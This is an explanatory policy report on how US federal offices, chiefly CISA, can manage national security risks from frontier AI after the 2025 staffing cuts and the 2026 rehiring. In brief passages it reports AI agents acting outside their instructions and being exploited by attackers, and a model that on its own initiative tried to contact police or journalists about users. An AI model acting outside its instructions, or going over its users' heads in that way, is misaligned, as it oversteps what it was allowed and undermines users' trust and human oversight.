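# US federal capacity to manage national security risks from AI after cuts to cybersecurity and technology offices

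## What must the government be able to do about AI risks, and which offices do it?

To manage national security risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the US government must be able to find out what the most powerful AI models can do, change its rules when a model can do something dangerous, and limit the damage when something goes wrong. About a dozen federal offices share this work, most of them alongside older jobs such as protecting government networks, catching criminals or guarding nuclear secrets. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has cut the staff of several of these offices and closed others, partly through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative that drove many federal job cuts in 2025. In 2026, with AI models now good at hacking, the administration began hiring again in some of these offices.

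Government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of military research. Private companies, however, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this "a public problem in private hands". The companies know how the models work, while the government knows about weapons, spies and power grids and has the duty to protect the country.

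Three dangers in particular have made AI a national security matter. First, the best models can find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks on them and carry out complex operations with little human help, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote in a one-page brief on the AI order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Second, models may also help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. There is still a gap between a high test score and a working weapon, and only people with access to weapons data can judge well how large it is. Yet the classified tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 cover only hacking. Third, AI agents, programs that browse the web, run code and manage files with little supervision, can act outside their instructions. Attackers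 were already exploiting this in commercial products by early 2026, according to Mahmood (2026) in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms mean the same thing in law for now. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

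### State capacity and its three functions

State capacity is a government's practical ability to do what it has decided to do. It takes people, skills, money, legal authority, access and coordination, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. An agency can have experienced staff but lack access. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), did not get early use of Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An agency can also have money for a post and nobody to fill it. According to Mahmood, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000.

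Egan and colleagues divide what the government must be able to do about AI into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. The division is useful because an office can be good at one and have no part in the others.

Situational awareness means knowing what new models can do and what that means for national security. One task is to find out, before a company releases a model, whether the model would help someone design a nuclear weapon. The company can't determine this alone, because a thorough test needs government experts and classified data. Anthropic has therefore worked on it since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. This kind of testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, also gives the government time to prepare before the same capabilities spread. Cheaper, foreign and freely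 downloadable models have tended to match the best model soon afterwards. Many of the sensible responses, such as better defences for power grids or more work on biodefence, lie outside AI and take a long time to put in place.

Policy agility is the ability to change rules and decisions quickly when the evidence calls for it. Suppose that a developer is about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it up and let others run it), and a test shows that the model can automate catastrophic cyberattacks. Officials have to decide before publication which legal power, if any, lets them intervene, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. An ordinary federal regulation typically takes two to three years, but agencies can skip the public comment period for "good cause", and a president who declares a national emergency can draw on more than 130 statutory powers, most of them otherwise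 dormant. Egan and colleagues want officials to work out in advance which of these faster options fits which case, and to record the answers in playbooks.

An agile government need not regulate more. In early 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter asking for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and Egan and colleagues cite it as advice that would have done the country great harm if policymakers had taken it. Mahmood wants federal forecasters partly so that the government can remove rules sooner. He argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen AI's energy shortage years earlier and started deregulating then. Both sides of the argument about regulation therefore want a government that can anticipate developments in AI, though they disagree about how it should respond.

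Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an AI-related emergency and learn from it. Ordinary cyber defence offers a model. In 2024 a supplier disclosed a critical flaw in its VPN, a product that lets staff connect to an office network from outside, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect every copy within two days. An AI emergency might hit banks, power and defence at the same time. A much larger group of people would need to act with similar speed, many of them in private companies that CISA cannot command.

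A memo from the Biden years, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, has a worked example in which all three functions come into play:

1. A company discovers during development that its new model can find and exploit software flaws on its own.
2. It worries about attacks on critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, banking and telecommunications, mostly in private ownership, whose failure would endanger the country), and reports the finding to a government coordinator.
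3. The coordinator sorts the report and passes it to CISA.
4. CISA checks the claim, then arranges for the developer and the infrastructure companies to use the same model to find and patch flaws in old systems.

At least two of these steps would go differently now. Developers of the most powerful models then had to report to the government by law, under an order President Biden issued in 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and critics thought it stretched a wartime power to cover peacetime regulation. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the company can now choose whether to make the report in step 2. Step 3 would change because Trump has since told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA taking part. Axios described an earlier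 draft of that plan as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying and warning about flaws.

### The offices and their powers

The NSA, in the table below, is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency. "National security systems" are the networks used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The Pentagon now uses the name Department of War.

| Office | Its part in managing AI risks | Main function | Legal power or voluntary cooperation |
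|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (DHS) | Defends civilian federal networks; helps owners of critical infrastructure | Incident response, situational awareness | Can give orders to civilian agencies; can only advise companies |
| CAISSI (Commerce, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) | Tests frontier models, some before release | Situational awareness | Voluntary agreements with developers |
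| National Security Agency (War) | Protects national security systems; runs classified tests of models' hacking ability | Situational awareness, incident response | Can compel action on national security systems; developers cooperate by choice |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, ONCD (White House) | Coordinates cyber policy across agencies | Policy agility | Coordination only |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Brings together intelligence on AI threats; its director also leads White House AI policy | Situational awareness, policy agility | Authority within the intelligence agencies, not over developers |
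| FBI (Justice) | Investigates crimes that involve AI; warns likely victims | Incident response | Criminal law; companies' advance precautions are voluntary |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, CWMD (DHS) | Works against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats inside the country | Situational awareness, incident response | No power over AI developers |
| Nuclear laboratories (Energy) | Supply weapons expertise and classified facilities for testing models | Situational awareness | Secrecy law protects weapons data; developers submit models by choice |
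| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; works with banks | Incident response | The clearinghouse is voluntary; sanctions apply to foreign persons |
| State, including its Bureau of Emerging Threats | Follows threats from foreign technology; aligns policy with allies | Situational awareness, policy agility | Diplomacy |
| In-house technology teams, such as the US Tech Force | Bring engineers into agencies for a year or two | Supports all three | None |

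Most of the legal powers in this list apply to the government itself. CISA can issue two kinds of order. A Binding Operational Directive deals with a widespread weakness and gives agencies a few days to a month to fix it, while an Emergency Directive deals with an active threat and allows hours or days. Neither covers national security systems, where the NSA has a similar power, and Egan and colleagues add that CISA's orders do not bind independent agencies. Power companies and hospitals can choose whether to follow a directive. The FBI can act against private persons, but generally only after someone has broken the law. Trump's June order adds no new offence, but tells the Attorney General to give priority to existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud when the offender uses AI.

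The same order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), shows how far the government relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Earlier drafts set this period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The developer can decline at every point, and one clause bars using the section to justify any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

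Trump explains this design in the order's opening section. He credits America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation, and he says working closely with the companies is the way to get the best and most secure technology into use quickly. Experience up to late 2025 partly supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly gave CAISI early access to their main models, and in September 2025 both said that testers from CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards.

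Egan and colleagues, who report this, also explain why it might not last. Google's and xAI's most recent model documents at the time did not mention sharing information with the government. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help officials with tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because doing so might lead to liability and regulation. A company that discloses a troubling finding can also look worse than competitors that kept quiet. Anthropic, for example, drew criticism after reporting that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to contact the police or journalists about users' misconduct, though later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models. The accord on internal controls and audits that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, the obvious fallback, lapsed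 on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later. If a developer stopped cooperating, the government would probably have to find another legal power before it could examine the model.

Some of the offices have a weak legal basis. Mahmood points out that Congress has authorised neither CAISSI nor the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. Critics of the cuts might worry that a president could abolish them at will. Mahmood worries that a future administration could use them for its own purposes, as he believes the Biden administration did. A statute would address both concerns.

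The table also doesn't show who has influence with the president. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*) and leads its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. CISA, which has the longest list of duties towards infrastructure companies, was absent from public discussion of the task force in its first weeks (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

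### How to measure capacity

Figures about federal capacity are easy to misread because some count employees and others count authorised positions, which may be vacant. *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, published by International Business Times UK, gives one figure of each kind for CISA. Roughly 1,000 people left the agency in the first months of Trump's second term, and his budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed eliminating 1,083 authorised positions, from 3,732 down to 2,649. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake, because an agency can lose employees while keeping their positions, and it can eliminate vacant positions without losing any employees.

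The position cuts were also only proposed. The president's budget request to Congress can differ a lot from the appropriation, which is the money Congress grants by law, and an agency's plans may match neither. In spring 2026, Trump's request for the following year would have cut as much as $707 million and 766 full-time staff from CISA, while the agency's acting director was telling employees of plans to hire more than 300 people. An agency may also commit less money than Congress appropriates. Appropriations documents show $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2024, but Egan and colleagues think the amount committed may have been closer to $6 million.

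Hiring figures need the same care. The Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025, was to have cohorts of 1,000 fellows, and it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. By late November 2026 it had hired nearly 500 people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Only the number hired bears on present capacity, and even some of those people may not have started work. In September about 250 prospective recruits to CISA were still waiting for security clearances. Hiring figures also leave out departures. The White House said in November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, but it did not say how the agency's total staff would change.

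All of these measure inputs, the resources that go into an agency. Outputs are the services it produces, such as directives, model tests or warnings to companies. Outcomes are the end results, chiefly attacks and accidents avoided. The FBI's account of Operation Blackout, its campaign against scam centres, includes both outputs and an outcome. In remarks that appear in Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel cited three outputs: nearly $17 billion seized, more than 14,000 devices taken and over 11,000 Americans warned. He also claimed more than $690 million in prevented losses, an outcome that can only be estimated because nobody can observe losses that did not happen.

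The distinction weakens both sides' arguments in the dispute over the cuts. A former senior CISA official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less". The official was well placed to know about the agency's outputs, but the statement does not establish that any attack succeeded as a result. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that he cared more about having the right people in the right roles than about reaching a headcount target. He may be right that headcount is a poor measure, but to show that the agency does as well with fewer people, he would need figures on its services, and preferably on results.

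The government did not always do this work well even when it had plenty of staff. It published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and then made no substantive revision for eight years, although the threats had changed dramatically. Officials released a draft update in late 2024, before the cuts began, but had not finalized it by November 2025. Comparisons of the government's capacity before and after January 2025 have to account for the fact that some of this work was already late.

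## What did CISA lose, and how much has been rebuilt?

CISA had about 3,400 employees before Trump's second term began in January 2025 and about 2,200 in June 2026. It has been hiring since then, and by late November 2026 it probably had around 2,400. Published estimates of the loss range from 29 percent to "more than a third" because some widely used figures are based on positions or forecasts rather than actual employees.

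### How the staff left

In early 2025 the administration dismissed probationary employees, who were new to their jobs and easy to fire. They included members of CISA's red teams, who simulate attacks on a network to find its weak points before real attackers do (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

Far more people left through buyouts. More than 600 left in the second round alone, which DHS called its Workforce Transition Program. Cybersecurity Dive reported that roughly 1,000 employees had left by mid-2025 through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs. That number excludes contractors, many of whom stopped working for CISA when their contracts were abruptly canceled. The buyouts were officially voluntary, but one former senior official quoted by International Business Times UK did not know "anyone who wanted to leave".

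Transfers to immigration work account for very few of the losses. Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director until February 2026, told lawmakers that 70 employees had moved to other parts of DHS in a year and about 30 had come the other way. Nextgov's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026) reported that only a "handful" went to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Net transfers to the rest of DHS made up about 40 of the roughly 1,000 people CISA lost. These figures exclude anyone who resigned rather than move. Some people probably did, because the administration sent certain employees to unrelated jobs across the country, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

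More employees received layoff notices during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Utility Dive counted at least 998 people who had quit, lost their jobs or transferred by January 2026. That is almost the same as the mid-2025 estimate, so either the earlier estimate was a little high or the autumn layoffs removed few people.

In November 2025 Gottumukkala said that roughly 40 percent of positions in CISA's key mission areas were vacant. Two months later he told the House Homeland Security Committee that "we have the staff that we need". Both statements could be true if CISA could do without most of the vacant positions, and Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, repeatedly asked whether anyone had checked. Gottumukkala answered that capability "is measured by outcomes, not headcount", and Walkinshaw concluded that there was no analysis (Government Executive, 2026).

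In 2026 a shutdown that affected only DHS lasted 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April. Three days before it began, Gottumukkala (2026) told a House subcommittee in his written testimony, *Oversight Hearing*, that CISA counted 2,341 employees, 888 of whom would keep working without pay. He expected CISA to keep responding to imminent threats and running its operations centre around the clock, but to stop strategic planning, writing security guidance and developing new technical capabilities. In late March his successor, Nick Andersen, confirmed that 60 percent of the workforce was on furlough, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*.

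Some employees did not come back. CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026) reports that Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress on 3 June that CISA had about 2,200 people, compared with 3,400 before Trump's second term, and that 2,800 would be ideal. If his rounded figure of 2,200 is close to the actual number, the agency had lost around 140 people in less than four months.

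### Reconciling the staffing figures

| Figures | Fall | What they count | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,732 to 2,649 | 29% | Funded positions, existing and proposed | CISA's budget justification for fiscal 2026 |
| 3,292 to 2,324 | 29% | Projected full-time staff under the same proposal | Supplement to the fiscal 2026 budget |
| 3,732 to 2,865 | 23% | Funded positions, existing and proposed | CISA's budget justification for fiscal 2027 |
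| 3,400 to 2,341 | 31% | Employees, January 2025 to February 2026 | Mullin's testimony for the first, Gottumukkala's for the second |
| 3,400 to 2,200 | 35% | Employees, January 2025 to June 2026, rounded | Mullin's testimony |

The first two rows describe one proposed cut in different units. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) took its numbers from CISA's budget justification, which lists positions. Defense One (2025) used a supplement that projects the size of the workforce. Those projections appear to be in full-time equivalents, which count a full-time position left empty for six months of the year as half. CISA's headcount in February 2026 was 17 above the 2,324 in the proposal, so the agency had shrunk to nearly the size Trump asked for without waiting for Congress to agree.

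Another commonly cited drop, from about 3,400 employees to 2,400, is also 29 percent. The starting figure matches Mullin's, and the end figure is slightly above CISA's own count in February. "Nearly a third" was a fair description from mid-2025 until the DHS shutdown. "More than a third" fits only Mullin's June figure, but some reports had already applied it to the end of 2025. CISA's website can also be out of date. In July 2025, its staff biography *Kevin Diana* still gave the agency "nearly 3,300 employees", weeks after about 1,000 had left.

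The 40 percent vacancy rate is close to the 37 percent that the same numbers give for February 2026, when CISA had 2,341 employees for 3,732 positions. In January 2025, when it had about 3,400 employees, the rate would have been 9 percent with the same number of positions. But an earlier audit by DHS's inspector general found a 38 percent vacancy rate in the cybersecurity division, according to Federal News Network, so some of the vacancies in "key mission areas" may be older than the cuts.

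### What Trump proposed and what Congress enacted

Trump's budget for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, would have cut CISA's funding by about $495 million. In January 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion, a cut of about $300 million, and set aside $20 million of it to hire for "critical positions", according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The bill also required CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, as Briefly's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* reported. The clause set no minimum number, so an acting director who believes he has enough staff could claim to be complying.

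A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up DHS's funding for three months. The department's fiscal 2026 appropriations act became law on 30 April, 27 days after Trump published his fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*.

This timing explains part of the confusion about the fiscal 2027 request. A summary of the request shows a $707 million cut to CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026). Another budget document shows a $361 million cut, and SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that the two may use different baselines because there was no 2026 DHS appropriation to compare with. CISA's own budget overview shows a net reduction of more than $385 million, to a total of $2.49 billion, according to AFCEA,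 an association for military and government communications professionals.

Different baselines can't easily explain the largest figure, a cut of $707 million. If that cut left $2.49 billion, CISA would have started with about $3.2 billion, but its budget was only about $3 billion when Trump took office. The $707 million may instead be a gross figure that ignores money and duties moving into CISA from elsewhere, such as some of the CWMD office's research. The net figure is a better guide to what CISA would have to spend. If the act of 30 April kept the $2.6 billion from January, the request would cut only about $110 million more.

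The request would eliminate 867 positions (the source of the rounded "about 900"), or 766 full-time equivalents. Most of those positions would be vacant, and the 2,865 that remain would exceed the number of employees CISA had in June by over 600. The request is therefore compatible with Mullin's plan to hire 600 people. Congress does not appear to have enacted CISA's fiscal 2027 funding yet.

### Which services ended or shrank

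CISA continued much of its work on federal networks. Gottumukkala's testimony lists three emergency directives in 2025 and 257 additions to its catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. In June 2026 Andersen announced a directive that would have agencies rank flaws by risk instead of rushing to apply every patch, which makes sense when AI models are finding more flaws than anyone can fix at once. According to International Business Times UK, CISA has also started CI Fortify, which helps infrastructure owners keep vital services running during a serious disruption.

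CISA's heavier losses were in its work with companies, states, local governments and other countries. For most critical infrastructure, CISA can offer only this kind of advice and support.

Evidence about these services comes mostly from interviews. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, a review of the agency's first year under Trump, relies heavily on anonymous sources. Two of the critics it names, Caitlin Durkovich and Jeff Greene, have long experience but also a commercial interest, because they now run a firm that offers services CISA has scaled back. But Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, also said that a "lot of the best and brightest have left".

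CISA's red teams lost members but still exist. A red team could test defences against AI-enabled attacks by giving a model the same task an attacker would, such as linking several minor flaws into a route to a water company's pumps, and repeating the test after each repair. Such attacks are becoming cheaper, so more organisations need testing than before. AI tools should also let each tester do more testing, so a smaller team with good access to them might run as many tests as the old one did. CISA got access to Mythos late, which made that harder.

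CISA's stakeholder engagement division, which dealt with businesses, foreign governments, and state and local officials, had effectively closed by early 2026, CyberScoop reported. It still had 145 positions on paper, and the fiscal 2027 budget request would eliminate 120 of them, according to MeriTalk. CISA justifies the cuts by saying it wants to concentrate on its role as national coordinator and on its work with the departments responsible for each industry, such as the Energy Department for electricity. DHS also disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where companies and officials could discuss sensitive matters.

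If a new model found hundreds of flaws in software that runs power stations, someone would have to reach the software's makers and the stations' operators before attackers obtained a similar model. Officials can do this much faster if they already know whom to call. One industry source told CyberScoop that its regular meetings with CISA's leaders had stopped and that it could no longer get a response from the agency. The federal department responsible for a sector could pass the warning on to that sector, but flaws in software that several sectors share would still need a coordinator.

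CISA's regional staff help organisations too small to have their own security experts. Trump's fiscal 2026 request would have cut the integrated operations division, which includes the regional offices, from 827 positions to 500, according to ExecutiveGov. Schools lost support even without that cut, according to Doug Levin, who directs an information-sharing group for them. He told Cybersecurity Dive that staff in regional offices "are simply not available to provide services anymore". The time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack is getting shorter, so a rural water utility with one part-time technician may need urgent advice on which machine to disconnect. Federal agencies must now fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, but no such rule covers the utility.

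CISA's Secure by Design campaign pushed companies to build safer software from the start, and hundreds signed its pledge to improve in seven areas. The campaign's leaders left at the start of Trump's term, and a year later CISA had done nothing publicly with it. Of all the services CISA lost, this one might have mattered most against AI in the long run, because safer software has fewer flaws for a model to exploit, and one manufacturer's improvement protects every customer, including those who never install patches. It is uncertain whether the campaign was strong enough to bring that about. Greene, a former head of CISA's cybersecurity work, thought it was "starting to have [a] real effect", but the pledge was voluntary and he gave no measurements.

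Election security was one of the first services CISA cut. It ended funding for outside programmes and largely halted its support for state and local election officials. In July 2025 Morelle and Padilla (2025), the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that oversee elections, were still asking what remained. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the fiscal 2027 budget request would formally eliminate CISA's work on elections and chemical plant safety, and leave the agency with fewer security advisers across the country. AI lets an attacker write a convincing personal message to every county clerk in a state, or scan every voter registration website for flaws in an afternoon. CISA's support could have helped officials find and fix such weaknesses first. It would have helped less against faked videos of candidates, since the agency had largely stopped countering misinformation before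 Trump returned to office.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supplies threat intelligence and security services to state and local governments, lost its federal funding, as did a second such centre. An attacker with AI agents can try the same break-in on hundreds of counties at once, varying the details each time. A shared centre can use evidence from the first county to warn the others, which might each see only a single strange event on their own. A centre can stay open without federal money, but the counties that can't pay for such services themselves are also likely to be the easiest targets.

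Mullin wants CISA to rely more on the states. He told Congress that 2,800 people would be enough if CISA had the right partnerships and could put the money it saved into grants for state and local governments. CyberScoop noted that the administration had not proposed shifting the money. DHS did offer $91.7 million to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments under existing programmes in 2025. The state and local programme has already lapsed once and, as of June 2026, was due to expire again that September.

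CISA also had fewer people to write the rule that will require infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Congress set a deadline of October 2025, CISA moved it to May 2026, and Gottumukkala warned that a shutdown would delay the rule further. Most cyberattacks in the United States go unreported, so without the rule the government often won't learn that attackers have started using a new AI technique.

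All this is evidence that CISA has stopped or reduced some of its work, but nobody has yet measured the effect on the organisations it served. In August 2026 Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to do so. They want it to trace changes in CISA's workforce, including contractors, over five years, which is long enough to include the vacancies from before the cuts. They also want to know which programmes changed, what infrastructure owners noticed, and what data CISA uses to plan its staffing, the question that Gottumukkala had not answered in January.

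### The hiring drive

In the spring, Andersen planned to hire about 300 people. By June 2026 the plan was for 329 "mission-critical" staff, and he expected to make 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Mullin meanwhile raised the goal to about 600. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reported that at least 250 people held tentative offers in September. The White House's November figures were over 200 people added and over 400 expected, and it announced a waiver of the usual hiring limits at the same time.

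*U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) gives Andersen's figures as roughly 400 candidates going through hiring or clearance and at least 600 additional hires planned. The 400 candidates and the 400 expected hires are probably mostly the same people, and together with the 200 already added they probably make up Mullin's 600. Adding all the figures to get 1,200 recruits would therefore probably count many people twice. But "additional" could also mean 600 on top of the 200, so the table below includes both readings.

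The table starts from Mullin's figure of 2,200 employees in June 2026 and assumes that all the recruits arrive. The second column shows the result if 10 percent of those 2,200 left over a year, an illustrative rate. The third assumes that people keep leaving as fast as they did between February and June, about 450 a year, which is pessimistic because most of those months fell in a shutdown.

| Recruits since June 2026 | Nobody leaves | 10 percent leave | Losses continue at the February–June pace |
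|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in total | 2,800 | 2,580 | 2,350 |
| 200 so far and 600 more | 3,000 | 2,780 | 2,550 |

Even the best result in the table leaves CISA 400 people short of its January 2025 staffing. In the worst, CISA would hire 600 people and end up about where it was before the shutdown. We can't tell which column is closest without figures for departures since June. A speaker at a congressional hearing on 19 November said CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported. That implies a staff of slightly more than 2,400, which is what 2,200 plus 200 would give if almost nobody had left since June. But the speaker may have been repeating an older figure, since "nearly 1,000" has been the standard number for CISA's losses since mid-2025.

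CISA has hired at the necessary speed before. Between July 2021 and August 2023 it took on more than 1,300 people, about 50 a month, bringing its total to 3,161, according to a CISA blog post. If the 200 recruits of 2026 all arrived after the drive began in June, the recent pace is around 35 a month. At that rate the other 400 would arrive by about November 2027, compared with summer 2027 at the older rate. Security clearances are the main delay, and waiving hiring limits doesn't speed them up. CISA's managers told the inspector general that hiring someone who needs a new clearance typically takes six to 12 months. Many of the people who received offers in June 2026 would therefore start only in the first half of 2027.

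Six hundred recruits are also not equivalent to 600 of the people who left. Virtually all of CISA's senior officials had gone by mid-2025, according to an internal memo, and the agency lost the leaders of its programmes on ransomware, threat hunting and secure software. Greene doubts that many will return, since almost everyone he knows who left "is making more money and working fewer hours". New staff will need time to learn the work and win the trust of companies. But Andersen expects AI to change the minimum skills CISA needs, and people hired for those skills in 2026 may do some tasks better than their predecessors. The agency's duties have also grown. MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees, With 180 Job Offers Expected* quotes Andersen as saying that Trump's June order put "an awful lot of responsibility" on agencies like CISA. The staffing level of January 2025 may therefore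 no longer be the right standard.

### The October 2026 strategy

On 26 October CISA published a ten-page strategy through 2030, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. Its main goals are to remove hackers already inside critical infrastructure before they do damage, and to concentrate on the systems whose failure would hurt the country most. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported that CISA will give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", the strategy's term for general preparation for any kind of emergency. CISA will also help the White House build a National Risk Register, which is meant to identify and quantify risks to infrastructure.

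Focusing on the most important systems is sensible for an agency with a third fewer people, but AI makes it riskier. When AI reduces the effort an attack takes, criminals can go after small targets that previously weren't worth attacking, and this strategy gives those targets the least help.

AI is a small part of CISA's 2030 strategy. CISA promises to lead the assessment and deployment of AI for critical infrastructure and to work with infrastructure owners against threats that use AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026). Utility Dive judged that the strategy pays little attention to emerging technologies, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

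Several aims of CISA's 2030 strategy depend on the kind of staff that the administration has cut or proposed to cut. CISA plans to build up its ten regional offices and equip their advisers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026), but the fiscal 2027 budget request would reduce the number of security advisers. The strategy also calls for closer work with international partners, though the request would close the offices that deal with them. It promises new guidance on software security, which Secure by Design used to cover.

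CISA is supposed to review its core services to decide which to keep. The strategy does not identify any service that will receive fewer resources, and its first deadline, 25 December 2026 (60 days after publication), is for starting the review. CISA must then present a plan for carrying out the strategy and measuring the results by 24 April 2027 (180 days after publication), and report on progress within a year. By April, many of the 400 expected recruits could have started work in jobs that CISA defined before deciding which services to keep.

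## Which other technology and security offices were closed or reduced?

Outside CISA, the administration closed the technology consultancy 18F, turned the US Digital Service into the home of DOGE, dismissed the board that investigated major cyberattacks, and shut or merged several offices that tracked foreign hackers and propagandists. Most of these offices were small, but more than 16,500 people across the government had left IT jobs since Trump took office, according to official data in FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* (June 2026). The main replacement programme, the US Tech Force, had brought in about 500 people by November.

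The security offices were responsible for countering threats directly, including attacks and propaganda that use AI. The technology teams mostly gave technical help to other agencies, some of which now have to buy AI products or defend against them.

| Office | What happened | People affected | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board (DHS) | Lost all its members, January 2025 | The whole board | Apparently no standing body |
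| Foreign-influence offices at the FBI and State | Closed, February and April 2025 | Unclear | Other FBI investigators; no direct successor at State |
| Cyber and foreign-influence centres (intelligence director's office) | Merged into other units under a plan of August 2025 | Part of a planned cut of over 40 percent across the office | Analysts elsewhere in the office |
| Cyber bureau (State) | Split in 2025 | Unclear | Bureau of Emerging Threats and what remains of the old bureau |
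| NSA | Lost its director and deputy director, April 2025 | Two leaders, plus a smaller workforce | A new director |
| 18F (General Services Administration) | Closed, March 2025 | 85 to 90 | Agencies' own staff, contractors, Tech Force |
| US Digital Service (White House) | Became the US DOGE Service, January 2025 | Dozens | US DOGE Service, Tech Force |
| AI specialists hired in 2023–24, including the DHS AI Corps | Many still on probation when mass dismissals began | Unclear, out of about 250 | Remaining specialists, Tech Force |

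### Security offices

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious cyberattacks and published what had gone wrong. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and senior officials and private experts served on it part-time. Its best-known report, from 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into its systems and reading American officials' email. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, to stop what he called the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone companies.

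After a serious accident with an AI system, the developer would know most about the cause but would also have the strongest reasons to play down its mistakes. A review board can check the developer's account against those of victims and officials, then tell other companies what to change. This board would have needed reform to do that well, because it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence and some of its members worked in the industry it was reviewing. No new board appears to have replaced it, though dismissing the members could have been a first step toward reform. Officials can still set up an inquiry after an incident, but they would have to find investigators and negotiate access each time.

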